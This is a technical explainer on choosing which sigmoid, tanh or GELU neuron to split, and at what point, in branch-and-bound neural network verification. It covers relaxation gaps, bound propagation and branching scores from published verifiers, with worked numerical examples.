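# Choosing which smooth-activation neuron to split, and where, in neural network verification

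## Why a smooth network has to be split, and the two choices each split requires

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some region, whereas testing can only try a sample of those inputs. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input on which the network behaves incorrectly), or no answer because time ran out.

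The usual formulation combines the network and the required property into a single function h, where h(x) is positive exactly when the network's output on input x is acceptable. The verifier then has to prove that h(x) > 0 for every x in an input region C. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) deals mainly with the standard special case, the robustness of an image classifier. There, C contains every image whose pixels all lie within a small distance ε of the pixels of x₀, an image the network classifies correctly. The function h(x) is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If h(x) is positive throughout C, no change to x₀ within that limit can change the classification.

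Finding the exact minimum of h over C would show whether the property holds, but it is too hard in general. If a network computed only weighted sums, it would be a linear function, and linear programming could find its minimum. Real networks also pass each sum through an activation function, which is a curve or a kinked line. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) points out that adding even the simplest common activation function, ReLU, which is max(z, 0), makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Verifiers therefore compute a lower bound, a number that is easier to compute and cannot exceed the true minimum. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the property may or may not hold, because the true minimum may still be positive.

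### Bounding the output with straight lines

Write z for the weighted sum that enters a neuron and σ for its activation function. For every neuron the verifier first computes a pre-activation interval: two numbers l and u such that z stays between them whatever input from C goes into the network. Over that interval it replaces the curve with a pair of straight lines, one below and one above:

a·z + b ≤ σ(z) ≤ a′·z + b′ for every z from l to u.

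This pair of lines is a linear relaxation, and the area between them, called the relaxation gap, is a common measure of how loose the relaxation is.

Bound propagation combines these local lines into a bound on h, working from the output back to the input. Suppose the verifier has already established that

h(x) ≥ A₁y₁ + … + Aₘyₘ + c,

where y₁ to yₘ are the outputs of one layer, so that yⱼ = σ(zⱼ). One backward step removes the curves. Where the coefficient Aⱼ is positive, a smaller yⱼ makes the sum smaller, so the lower line is the safe replacement. Where Aⱼ is negative, the upper line is. The result is

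h(x) ≥ Σ Aⱼ(aⱼzⱼ + bⱼ) over the positive Aⱼ + Σ Aⱼ(a′ⱼzⱼ + b′ⱼ) over the negative Aⱼ + c.

Each zⱼ is itself a weighted sum of the outputs one layer further back, and substituting that sum costs no accuracy at all. The inequality now has the form it started with, one layer earlier. Repeating the step down to the input gives h(x) ≥ A₀·x + c₀, a linear function of the image. Over a box of radius ε around x₀ the smallest value of such a function lies at a corner, so

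h(x) ≥ A₀·x₀ − ε‖A₀‖₁ + c₀,

where ‖A₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If the right-hand side is positive, the proof is complete.

A toy network from Bunel and colleagues illustrates the gain. It has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLU neurons that receive x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. The output y is minus the sum of the two neurons' outputs, and the property to prove is y > −5. Each neuron's pre-activation value z lies between −4 and 4. Bounding the neurons separately gives an output of at most 4 for each, so y ≥ −8, which is too weak to prove the property. Bound propagation instead uses each neuron's upper line, (z + 4)/2, because both neurons have negative coefficients in y. The two z values are opposites, so they cancel, leaving y ≥ −4. This proves the property, and −4 is the exact minimum.

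The procedure is fast. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one of the leading verifiers, compares the procedure's running time to that of one backward gradient pass in training. The procedure also works with activations other than ReLU. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) derives bounding lines for sigmoid, tanh and arctan, and its method could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

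The verifier computes the intervals l to u with the same method. It treats each neuron as the output of a smaller network and bounds it, starting with the layers nearest the input. Loose lines in an early layer widen the intervals in the next layer, which makes the lines there looser too. In a deep network, the final bound can therefore be far below the true value.

### Choosing the lines for an S-shaped curve

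Many pairs of lines are valid for a given interval. S-shaped activations, such as sigmoid and tanh, are bounded increasing functions that curve upward and then downward. The best-known rule for choosing their lines comes from *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020), which introduced the verifier VeriNet. The rule is to use the line that leaves the smallest area between itself and the curve. There are up to three candidates to go through for the upper line.

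1. Draw the line through the two endpoints of the curve, at l and at u. It is a valid upper line exactly when its slope is no greater than the slope of the curve at u. If it is valid, no other upper line can beat it, since every upper line has to clear both endpoints.
2. If it fails, take the tangent to the curve at the point halfway between l and u. This tangent is valid if it lies on or above the curve at l.
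3. If that fails too, move the point of tangency to the right until the tangent just becomes valid. The resulting line passes through the curve at l and touches it again further along.

The lower line follows by symmetry. Henriksen and Lomuscio derive the midpoint in the second case by calculus, but it also follows from geometry. The area under a straight line over an interval is the interval's width times the line's height at the middle. The smallest-area upper line is therefore the one that is lowest at the middle, and no valid line can be lower there than the curve. The third case has no closed formula. Their program approaches the right point step by step from u, and every intermediate tangent is valid, so stopping early gives a slightly looser bound that is still correct.

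For the sigmoid on an interval from −2 to 2, the third case applies. The upper line touches the curve at about 0.92 and has slope 0.204.

Minimizing area is a sensible rule for one neuron, but it can give a worse bound for the network. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two sigmoid neurons, both with intervals from −2 to 2. With minimum-area lines, the lower bound on the output margin is −0.079 and the proof fails. With the tangents at the two ends of the interval, which enclose roughly six times the area, the bound rises to 0.177 and the proof succeeds. The likely reason is that each tangent is exact at its end of the interval. At z = −2, the sigmoid and its tangent are both 0.119, while the minimum-area lower line is 0.064. If the worst input drives an influential neuron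 to the end of its interval, accuracy there matters more than accuracy in the middle.

The effect is smaller on larger networks. On 20 trained networks, Zhang, Wu and their co-authors found that VeriNet's lines certified the larger safe radius on 13, and DeepCert, which chooses tangents slightly differently, did so on the other seven. The two never differed by more than about 3 percent. Recent verifiers also guard against the problem by tuning the slopes to raise the final bound. Still, much of the difficulty in choosing what to split arises because the relaxation gap is local to one neuron while the bound on h depends on the whole network.

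### Branch and bound

When the bound is negative and no counterexample is found, the verifier can split the problem and try again on each part. This is an old optimisation method called branch and bound. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers, designed on quite different principles, were special cases of it. Shi and colleagues use a version for networks with general activation functions, which repeats the following steps.

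1. Bound the whole problem once. If the bound is positive, stop: the property holds.
2. Otherwise put the problem into a pool of open subproblems.
3. Take a subproblem from the pool, pick a neuron whose interval in that subproblem runs from l to u, and pick a branching point p between them. Create two subproblems, one in which the neuron's interval runs from l to p and one in which it runs from p to u.
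4. Compute a new bound for each. Discard a subproblem whose bound is positive, and return the others to the pool.
5. Stop when the pool is empty, which proves the property, or when time runs out.

Practical verifiers also search for counterexamples, usually by gradient descent on h, before the loop and often inside it. They process many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. Li and colleagues report tens of thousands of subproblems for small control problems.

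A split raises the bound in more than one way. The most direct is that each half has a shorter interval, over which a pair of lines can follow the curve more closely. The split also adds information about the inputs: in the left half, only inputs that make z ≤ p matter. Plain bound propagation cannot use this, because, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes, it bounds each neuron independently. The method in *Beta-CROWN* (2021) recovers the information with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Wherever z ≤ p, the quantity β(z − p) is zero or negative, so

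h(x) ≥ h(x) + β(z − p).

The verifier bounds the right-hand side over the whole input box instead. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid lower bound for the left half, and the verifier searches for the β that gives the highest one. The right half works the same way with the sign reversed.

A verifier could also recompute the intervals of all later neurons after every split. Bunel and colleagues found that this can tighten the bound considerably, but that the extra computation is not always worth the time. Shi and colleagues leave the other neurons' intervals as they were and use the time for more splits.

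A verifier can also split the input region instead of the neurons. Li and colleagues do this for controllers with a handful of inputs, where it works well. But a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of one usually changes very little. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small problems but often inadequate on large networks, which is why verifiers split neurons.

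### ReLU neurons become exact, smooth ones do not

Unlike smooth activations, ReLU can sometimes be relaxed with no gap. If a neuron's interval lies entirely at or below zero, its output is always 0. If the interval lies entirely at or above zero, the output equals z. In both cases the upper and lower lines coincide with the function, and such a neuron is stable. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable. Its upper line runs from 0 at l to u at u, its lower line can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1, and there is a gap between them.

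Splitting an unstable ReLU neuron at zero makes it stable in both halves, so the neuron is exact from then on and never needs another split. Henriksen and Lomuscio use this to prove that their method is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it proves every true property given enough time. A network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ combinations of halves, and bound propagation is exact on each. For N = 300, 2ᴺ has 91 digits, so whether a verifier finishes in practice depends on the order in which it picks neurons. For sigmoid and tanh, the two authors claim only that the method is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true.

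The sigmoid curves upward to the left of zero and downward to the right, and its second derivative vanishes only at zero. GELU, the activation in many language models, is z times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its second derivative vanishes only at √2 and −√2. Neither function is linear on any interval, so splitting such a neuron shrinks the gap between the function and its linear bounds but never closes it.

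### Which neuron, and at what point

A verifier for ReLU networks therefore only has to choose which unstable neuron to split next. It always splits at zero, and a neuron is no longer a candidate once it has been split. In a smooth network, every neuron that feeds a nonlinear function remains a candidate even after it has been split, and the verifier must also choose a branching point from a continuous range.

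Trying every possible split is too slow. Shi and colleagues test sigmoid networks with six layers of 200 neurons, which gives on the order of a thousand candidates. Finding the actual new bound for both halves of each one would take about two thousand bound computations to choose a single split. Verifiers instead rank the neurons by a branching score, a quick estimate of how much each split would help, and choose the split point with a rule that takes almost no computation.

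A poor score or a poor rule cannot make a sound verifier prove something false. The two halves together cover every input that the parent subproblem covered, whichever neuron and point the verifier picks, and the lines on each half are valid there. If both halves have positive bounds, so does the parent. Counterexamples are also safe because the verifier checks them by running the actual network.

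This holds for the method, but programs that implement it can have bugs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 deliberately hidden counterexamples and found errors in three well-known verifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also cause errors, and Henriksen and Lomuscio say that VeriNet does not guard against it. Neither problem comes from how the verifier chooses its splits.

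The choices affect how many subproblems the verifier has to work through, and so whether it finishes. In the field's annual competition, a correct answer within the time limit earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing, according to the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026). There is no bonus for speed, so a better choice of neuron or branching point gains a verifier points only on problems it would otherwise have failed to finish.

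## What a split gains when no neuron ever becomes exact

Before comparing branching scores, it is useful to work out how much a split can help, which takes only a little geometry for a single neuron.

### The relaxation gap and its cubic law

Take an interval from l to u with width w and midpoint m, and suppose the curve bends downward over all of it, as tanh does to the right of zero. The minimum-area lines are then the chord through the curve's two endpoints, below, and the tangent at m, above. The area between them is w times their distance at m. There the tangent has height σ(m), and the chord has the average height of the two endpoints, so

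gap = w · (σ(m) − (σ(l) + σ(u))/2).

Where the curve bends upward, the chord is on top and the difference changes sign.

Over a narrow interval the second derivative σ″ hardly changes, so the curve is close to a parabola. Each endpoint is w/2 away from m, and there the parabola has moved away from its tangent by σ″(m)·(w/2)²/2. This gives

distance between the lines at the middle ≈ |σ″(m)| · w²/8,

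gap ≈ |σ″(m)| · w³/8.

Halving the interval therefore leaves each half with about an eighth of the original gap, so the two halves together have about a quarter. Cutting it into k equal pieces leaves about 1/k² of the gap. This rule works well even on wide intervals. For tanh on 0 to 3, the gap is 1.22 without a split, 0.32 with two equal pieces and 0.07 with four. Reducing a gap a hundredfold takes about ten pieces, and no number of pieces brings it to zero.

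In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) find the same pattern in networks with polynomial activations. They measure looseness by the vertical distance between the lines, which falls to about a quarter when a neuron's interval is halved. Their program never splits an interval narrower than one billionth.

The verifier can still complete a proof when the gap is above zero. If the true minimum of h is 0.1, it succeeds as soon as the errors from all neurons together lower the bound by less than 0.1. The closer the true minimum is to zero, the more splits the proof takes.

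### Returning to a neuron

Suppose the true minimum is 0.1, two neurons, A and B, lower the bound by 0.40 and 0.15, and their errors add up. The bound is then 0.1 − 0.55 = −0.45. Suppose also that splitting a neuron cuts its error to a quarter in each half.

1. Splitting A cuts its error to 0.10, and the bound rises to −0.15.
2. B now has the larger error. Splitting it brings the bound to −0.0375.
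3. A is ahead again, with 0.10 against 0.0375. Splitting A a second time brings the bound to +0.0375, which completes the proof.

If the verifier could split each neuron only once, as it does with ReLU, it would be stuck at −0.0375. It needs the third split, and three rounds of splitting produce eight subproblems. The gains also shrink, from 0.30 for the first split of A to 0.075 for the second.

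Splitting a neuron's input interval in half reduces the area between its bounding lines to an eighth in each half, but the distance between them only to a quarter. Bound propagation uses this distance, multiplied by a coefficient, not the area. A verifier that scores neurons by area will therefore tend to underrate those it has already split and return to them too late.

### Why crossing zero is the wrong test for tanh

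Some verifiers also apply the ReLU test for split candidates, whether the neuron's interval crosses zero, to smooth activations. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) consider only neurons with l < 0 < u for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid alike, and they skip any neuron they have already split.

We can check this habit with the gap formula. On 0 to 3, tanh is 0.905 at the midpoint, and its endpoint values, 0 and 0.995, average 0.498. The difference is 0.408, and multiplying it by the width, 3, gives a gap of 1.22.

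Tanh bends both ways between −1 and 1, so this interval needs the longer procedure for S-shaped curves. The best upper line starts on the curve at −1 and is tangent to it at about 0.458. Its height at zero is 0.055. The lower line is its mirror image, so the lines are 0.109 apart at the middle and the gap is 0.22.

The interval that does not cross zero thus has a gap more than five times as large. Its greater width explains some of the difference, but the gap is still 0.56 on 0 to 2, which is as wide as −1 to 1.

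| Interval for tanh | Zero inside? | Gap | Total gap after a split in the middle | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | yes | 0.22 | 0.16 | 26% |
| −3 to 3 | yes | 3.87 | 2.45 | 37% |
| 0 to 3 | no | 1.22 | 0.32 | 74% |
| 3 to 6 | no | 0.007 | 0.002 | 65% |

Tanh is almost straight near zero. Its second derivative is zero there and largest in magnitude at about ±0.66. A split at zero removes much less than three quarters of the gap, because the cubic law assumes a curve that bends only one way. Close to zero, tanh is roughly z − z³/3. For that curve, the gap on −h to h is h⁴/3 and the two halves together have h⁴/4, so the split removes only a quarter.

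The test selects the interval from −3 to 3, which has a very large gap. After a split at zero, neither half has zero in its interior, so the verifier stops considering the neuron for splitting. But each half still has a gap of 1.22, and a second split would be more efficient than the first, removing 74 percent of that gap.

Lin and Hong recognise that the gap for tanh and sigmoid depends on how the curvature changes across the interval. They use this to place the branching point in one set of experiments, but they still use the zero test to decide which neurons are candidates. In a worked example, they split a neuron whose interval is −0.04 to 0.09. Its gap is at least 0.0026 with ReLU, but with tanh it would be about 0.00001, and splitting the neuron would gain almost nothing.

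Their method proves more than bound propagation alone. On pen-stroke sequences of 35 steps, it certified 21 of the 50 samples that bound propagation had failed to certify for a tanh network with 16 hidden units, but none for one with 128. They did not run it without the zero test, so these results don't show how much the method loses by using the test. Computing the gap itself would take only a few evaluations of the activation function.

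Zero-crossing is easier to defend for GELU, where it is a reasonable rough guide because the curve bends most sharply at zero. The second derivative, (2 − z²) times the standard normal density, is largest there. The gap is 0.68 on the interval from −1 to 1 but only 0.04 from 2 to 4.

### A large gap with little effect on the output

Even an accurate gap describes only one neuron. Consider

h = 0.84 − 0.02·tanh(z₁) − tanh(z₂),

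where z₁ runs from 0 to 3, z₂ runs from 0 to 1, and the two vary independently. The first neuron's gap is 1.22 and the second's is 0.08. The true minimum of h is 0.059, so the property h > 0 holds.

Both coefficients are negative, so bound propagation uses the upper lines. They reach 1.176 at z₁ = 3 and 0.855 at z₂ = 1, and the bound is 0.84 − 0.024 − 0.855 = −0.039. The proof fails, and the verifier has to split one of the neurons in the middle:

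- Splitting the first neuron, which has the larger gap, gives bounds of −0.037 and −0.036. Both subproblems remain open.
- Splitting the second neuron gives 0.337 and 0.032. Both are positive, and the proof is complete.

The first neuron's gap is 15 times as large, but its weight in the output is 50 times smaller.

The sign of the coefficient matters too. If the first term were +0.02·tanh(z₁), bound propagation would use the lower line, which is the chord. The minimum would then be at z₁ = 0, where the chord meets the curve, and the neuron would add no error despite its gap of 1.22. This is why most branching scores weight a neuron's looseness by its influence on the output.

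### Direct and indirect gain

The only gain from a split discussed so far is tighter lines at the split neuron. Henriksen and Lomuscio call this the direct effect in *DEEPSPLIT*, a ReLU verifier that came after VeriNet, and distinguish it from the indirect effect, which is tighter intervals and lines in later layers.

With smooth activations, the indirect gain can be large because of the cubic law. A later neuron whose input interval narrows by 10 percent loses about 27 percent of its gap if the curvature stays the same, and splitting one early neuron can narrow many later intervals. The indirect gain can also be very uneven between the two halves of a split. Suppose a later tanh neuron's input is 3·tanh(z₁), with z₁ again between 0 and 3. The lines for tanh(z₁) put this input between 0 and 3.53, which gives the later neuron a gap of 1.57. After a split at z₁ = 1.5, the input in the right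 half is between 2.72 and 3.03, and the gap falls to about 0.0001. In the left half, the input still runs from 0 to 3.25, and the gap is 1.39.

A split brings this gain only if the verifier recomputes the later intervals. After each split, VeriNet repeats the propagation for the layers after the split neuron, since the split cannot change the intervals in earlier layers. With the fixed intervals of Shi and colleagues, the later neuron in the example would keep the interval 0 to 3.53 in both halves.

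The evidence on which policy is better comes mostly from ReLU networks. In DEEPSPLIT, which recomputes, Henriksen and Lomuscio compared a score that counts both effects with one that counts only the direct effect. On a network with two layers of 256 neurons, both solved the same 75 cases. The score with both effects needed 8,643 branches on average and the direct score needed 174,040, which made the direct score nearly 14 times slower. Henriksen and Lomuscio left sigmoid and tanh for future work, so the size of this advantage in smooth networks is unknown.

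By contrast, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, compute the intervals only once, before any split. This gives looser bounds but saves time, and the trade-off was worthwhile in their experiments. Ferrari, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, recompute the bounds of the later layers but consider the extra computation when they choose a neuron. They estimate it as the number of arithmetic operations required, which is higher for splits nearer the input.

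*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that fully recomputing the bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem for a network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, and describes an update that takes 0.3 seconds. The verifier stores a linear bound on each neuron in terms of the network's input, computed in the first pass. A split such as z ≤ p then becomes a linear constraint on the input. The verifier shrinks the input box to fit the constraint and evaluates the stored bounds again on the smaller box.

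For example, let z = x₁ + x₂ with both inputs between −1 and 1. In the branch where z ≤ −1, neither input can be above 0, so the input box shrinks to a quarter of its area. If a later neuron has the stored upper bound 2x₁ + 0.5, its upper limit drops from 2.5 to 0.5. The same method applies to any activation and any branching point.

A split at z = 0 would not shrink this box. If z is a weighted sum of the inputs, the constraint z ≤ p narrows an input's range only when that input's share of the total absolute weight is larger than the left piece's share of the neuron's interval. With thousands of pixels, hardly any input has a share that large. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second method, which leaves the box unchanged and applies the constraint directly to each later neuron's bound through a multiplier, much as Beta-CROWN does for the output. With one constraint, sorting finds the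 best multiplier exactly. With several, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round takes 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver stopped after ten iterations.

On a benchmark of vision transformers, which contain several kinds of smooth function, Zhou and colleagues raised the share of verified cases from 59 to 61 percent and halved the average time. Part of the indirect gain is therefore available for a modest amount of computation, even in verifiers that previously lacked it.

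The right branching score also depends on whether the verifier recomputes the intervals of later layers after a split. A score that counts only the direct gain undervalues neurons near the input if the verifier recomputes those intervals, while a score that includes the indirect gain overvalues them if the intervals stay fixed.

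## Scoring neurons by their share of the error in the output bound

VeriNet gets both a neuron's looseness and its influence on the output from one table, which it fills in while computing the bounds. Ranking the neurons afterwards takes only a few additions per neuron.

### One equation per neuron and a table of errors

The bound propagation described so far runs backward from the output. Henriksen and Lomuscio's VeriNet instead works forward from the input, with one linear equation q(x) for each neuron. The equation gives the value that would enter the neuron if every earlier neuron's output lay on its lower line. VeriNet also keeps an error matrix E, where E(k, h) is the most that neuron k's equation could change if the earlier neuron h's output lay on its upper line instead. The value entering neuron k therefore lies between q(x) plus the sum of the negative errors in row k and q(x) plus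 the sum of the positive ones.

For each layer the program does the following.

1. It minimizes the lower expression and maximizes the upper one over the input box. This gives l and u, and from them the two lines.
2. It passes the equation through the lower line, az + b, so that q becomes aq + b. It multiplies the errors inherited from earlier layers by a.
3. It adds a new column for the neuron's own error ε, the greatest vertical distance between its two lines anywhere from l to u.
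4. It multiplies the equations and the errors by the weights of the next layer.

At the output, the matrix has a row for each class and a column for each hidden neuron. It is 10 by 3,000 for the sigmoid and tanh digit classifiers that Henriksen and Lomuscio tested.

Keeping only one equation loosens the bounds. For tanh on 0 to 3, the upper and lower lines are 0.634 apart at z = 0 but 0.181 apart at z = 3. The matrix records 0.634 for the whole interval, so the largest output VeriNet allows is 0.995 + 0.634 = 1.629, although the upper line never exceeds 1.176. VeriNet avoids this loss for ReLU by using parallel lines, but on an S-shaped curve the two lines usually have different slopes.

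### The impact score

Let c be the correct class and T the set of rival classes that the verifier has not yet ruled out, meaning those whose upper bound is still above the lower bound of c. The impact score of a hidden neuron h is

s(h) = |T| · |min(E(c, h), 0)| + Σ max(E(t, h), 0), summed over the rivals t in T.

A negative error in row c reduces the lower bound of the correct class. This weakens the comparison with every rival, so the score counts it |T| times. A positive error in row t raises the upper bound of rival t and weakens only that comparison. The min and max drop errors of the opposite sign, which don't affect these bounds.

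Here is a case with two tanh neurons in the last hidden layer and two rivals, t₁ and t₂.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation interval | −1 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Own error ε | 0.109 | 0.634 |
| Weights into c, t₁, t₂ | −3, 2, −1 | −0.5, −0.2, 0.3 |
| Errors at c, t₁, t₂ | −0.327, 0.218, −0.109 | −0.317, −0.127, 0.190 |
| Impact score | 2 · 0.327 + 0.218 = 0.872 | 2 · 0.317 + 0.190 = 0.824 |

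VeriNet would split A.

The impact score ignores errors that cancel between outputs, while the bound accounts for them. To compare a rival with the correct class, VeriNet subtracts their errors neuron by neuron, then sums the results. Suppose a third neuron has an error of 0.5 in all three rows. It shifts the three outputs equally, so it adds nothing to the bound on any difference, yet its impact score is 1 and VeriNet would split it before A or B. Summing max(E(t, h) − E(c, h), 0) over the rivals would fix this and needs only the same matrix.

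### The error a split would remove

The impact score measures how much error a neuron currently contributes to the output bound. Splitting a ReLU neuron directly removes that amount, but splitting a tanh neuron does not.

If A and B are split at the midpoints of their intervals, A's own error falls only from 0.109 to 0.094 in each half, because tanh is nearly straight around zero, and its score drops by 0.12. B's error falls from 0.634 to 0.188 in the left half and 0.040 in the right, so its score drops by 0.58 even in the worse half. The impact score ranks A first, but splitting B reduces the score nearly five times as much. VeriNet splits at the output midpoint, about 0.55 for B, and splitting B still helps more than splitting A there.

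Every entry in a neuron's column is proportional to ε, so a verifier could correct the score by computing the lines for both halves, finding the fraction of ε that remains after the split, and scaling accordingly. This takes only a few evaluations of the activation function per neuron.

A split can loosen the relaxation at some points. On 0 to 3, the upper minimum-area line for tanh touches the curve at 1.5, at a height of 0.905. After a cut at 1.5, the two new upper lines have heights of 1.083 and 0.945 there. If the input that determines the bound puts the neuron near 1.5, both halves may get a worse bound than the parent. The parent's bound is still valid for each half, so the verifier can keep it, but then the split doesn't improve the bound.

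Xue (2024), in *Verification Based Trustworthiness Assurance for Deep Neural Networks*, addresses this problem with SigBaB, a verifier for sigmoid-like networks. SigBaB cuts the activation curve into segments based on where it bends up or down and on the parent's relaxation, then computes a pair of lines for each segment. This keeps the bounds from getting worse as the search goes deeper. SigBaB also has its own branching score, which Xue reports makes the search tree smaller.

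The direct evidence for VeriNet's score comes from ReLU networks. Neurify, an earlier verifier that uses the same error matrix, splits all the neurons in one layer before moving to the next. On fully connected digit classifiers, VeriNet proved most of the safe cases that needed branching about ten times faster than Neurify. On a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLU neurons, VeriNet proved 42 of 50 cases at a moderate perturbation and Neurify proved 37. Neurify was a weak baseline on that network because it started with the fully connected layers and skipped the convolutional ones.

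For sigmoid and tanh, Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet only with DeepPoly, which never splits, and they attribute most of the gain to their tighter lines. Shi and colleagues later ran VeriNet on six fully connected MNIST networks, with 100 images for each. It verified 65, 81 and 56 images on the three sigmoid networks, and 31, 30 and 16 on the three tanh networks. With splitting turned off, alpha-beta-CROWN still tunes its lines, and it verified 62, 81 and 62 images on the sigmoid networks and 65, 72 and 58 on the tanh networks, matching or beating VeriNet on five of the six. Because the two verifiers' bounds differ so much, we can learn little from these counts about how well VeriNet chooses neurons.

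In *Improving Robustness Verification of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions via Branching and Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2022) also rank sigmoid and tanh neurons by combining the looseness of the relaxation with the neuron's impact. They report gains of up to 35 percent over CROWN, which propagates bounds without splitting. Their method also tunes the bounds during the search, so how much of that gain comes from the score is unknown.

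### Adding the effect on later neurons

For image classifiers, the direct part of DEEPSPLIT's score is the same number as VeriNet's impact score. Henriksen and Lomuscio then add an estimate of the indirect effect. They work backward from the last hidden layer, whose neurons have only a direct score:

s(h) = direct score of h + Σ α(h, k) · s(k), summed over all neurons k in later hidden layers.

α(h, k) is the estimated fraction of neuron k's error that disappears when h becomes exact. A ReLU neuron's error disappears once its upper limit u falls to zero or its lower limit l rises to zero. So if h adds a positive error to u, α is that error divided by u, and if h adds a negative error to l, α is that error divided by l. For example, if k's interval runs from −1 to 2 and h adds 0.5 to the upper limit, α is 0.5/2 = 0.25. If k's score is 0.8, h's share of it is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

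This formula can't be applied to tanh as it stands. On an interval from 1 to 4, an error of −0.3 gives a fraction of −0.3, which makes no sense. (This problem never comes up with ReLU, because a ReLU neuron with that interval is already exact and has a score of zero.) For a smooth neuron, the score should depend on how much narrower the interval becomes. The distance between the lines shrinks roughly with the square of the width, so removing 0.3 from a width of 3 removes about 19 percent of the error. A smooth version of the score could use α = 1 − (1 − f)², where f is the fraction of the width removed. It would also need to account for the part of its own error that h keeps after the split.

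DEEPSPLIT also separates scoring from bounding. It ranks neurons with the error matrix, but computes intervals with both the matrix and backward propagation and keeps the tighter one. In the same ablation that tested the direct score alone, turning off backward propagation raised the average number of branches from 8,643 to about 1.47 million and reduced the solved cases from 75 to 72. Since the matrix gives its loosest bounds when the two lines have different slopes, there is at least as much reason to use it only for scoring in smooth networks.

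### Attribution scores in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and passes its hidden state from each step to the next. A verifier treats each step as another layer, so an error at the first step passes through all the later ones. Lin and Hong choose neurons for such networks with a gradient-based form of SHAP, an attribution method that divides a model's output among the values that contributed to it. They use it to estimate how much each hidden neuron contributes to the network's score for the correct class, with randomly perturbed copies of the input for comparison.

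The verifier keeps the neurons whose intervals cross zero, a filter that suits ReLU better than tanh, and takes the five with the largest attributions. It splits the earliest neuron first and recomputes the intervals at all later time steps after each split. If a branch still fails, the verifier moves to the next candidate. The limit is 31 splits, the number in a full tree five levels deep.

The time order makes sense given the indirect effect. The attribution is a weaker guide than the error matrix because it measures the real network's sensitivity and doesn't account for the lines. A neuron whose lines are 0.1 apart can therefore rank equally with one whose lines are 0.0001 apart. The attribution also covers only the correct class, not its rivals, and the verifier computes it once, before the first split.

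Lin and Hong raised the perturbation radius in steps of 0.001 until bound propagation first failed on a sample, then tried to certify the sample at that radius by splitting. They counted the sample as recovered if this succeeded. Each recovery therefore shows an improvement of at least one step, but the experiment did not measure how much further splitting could raise the certified radius.

On CIFAR-10 images cut into sequences of 8 steps, with 16 hidden tanh units, they recovered 35 of the 50 failed samples, and at 32 steps they recovered 16 of 50. With 64 hidden units, they recovered 30 at 8 steps and 4 at 32 steps. The limit of five candidates probably explains much of this drop, because the smallest of these networks has 128 hidden values across all its steps and the largest has 2,048. For ReLU with 16 units, 24 of 43 failed samples were recoverable at 8 steps and 18 of 50 at 32 steps.

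They also tested LSTMs, recurrent networks that use sigmoid and tanh gates to control what information is kept between steps. They placed each cut at the point that leaves the smallest total relaxation gap. On MNIST digits, the best result was with 2 steps and 8 hidden units, where splitting verified 38 of 49 previously failed samples. With 7 steps, it verified 15 of 50 with 8 units and 8 of 50 with either 16 or 32 units. Each extra step adds four relaxed gates, so the splits cover a smaller share of the total error.

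Lin and Hong acknowledge that they used only the first 50 test samples of each dataset, one type of perturbation and a single trained network per setting, and that a different random background could change the ranking. Their only baseline is bound propagation with no splits, which is a more serious gap for anyone choosing a score. They never ranked the same candidates another way, so the benefit of the attributions themselves is unknown.

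### Measuring the gap where the proof fails

VeriNet's error matrix records each neuron's worst error over its whole interval, but a failed proof usually depends on one input. When bound propagation ends with h(x) ≥ A₀·x + c₀, the right-hand side is smallest at a corner of the input box, where each coordinate of x takes its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if its coefficient is negative. If the bound is negative at this corner but the network behaves correctly there, the corner is a spurious counterexample.

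Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use this corner to rank ReLU neurons. For each neuron they take its pre-activation value z* at the corner and its coefficient A in the propagated bound. If A is negative, the score is

|A| · (height of the upper line at z* − ReLU(z*)).

If A is positive, the score is zero.

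In their example, one neuron has an interval from −2 to 18 and z* = 8, and another has an interval from −4 to 4 and z* = 0. The two neurons have equally large coefficients. The first interval is two and a half times as wide, but its upper line is only 1 above the ReLU at z*, while the second neuron's is 2 above, so the directional gap score picks the second neuron.

The score ignores lower lines because alpha-beta-CROWN can tune their slopes to reduce the error on that side. The upper line of an unstable ReLU neuron is fixed by l and u, so only a split can improve it. Including both sides in the score raised the average number of branches from 578 to 43,855 on one CIFAR-10 network and from 9 to 976 on another, counting only the problems that both versions solved.

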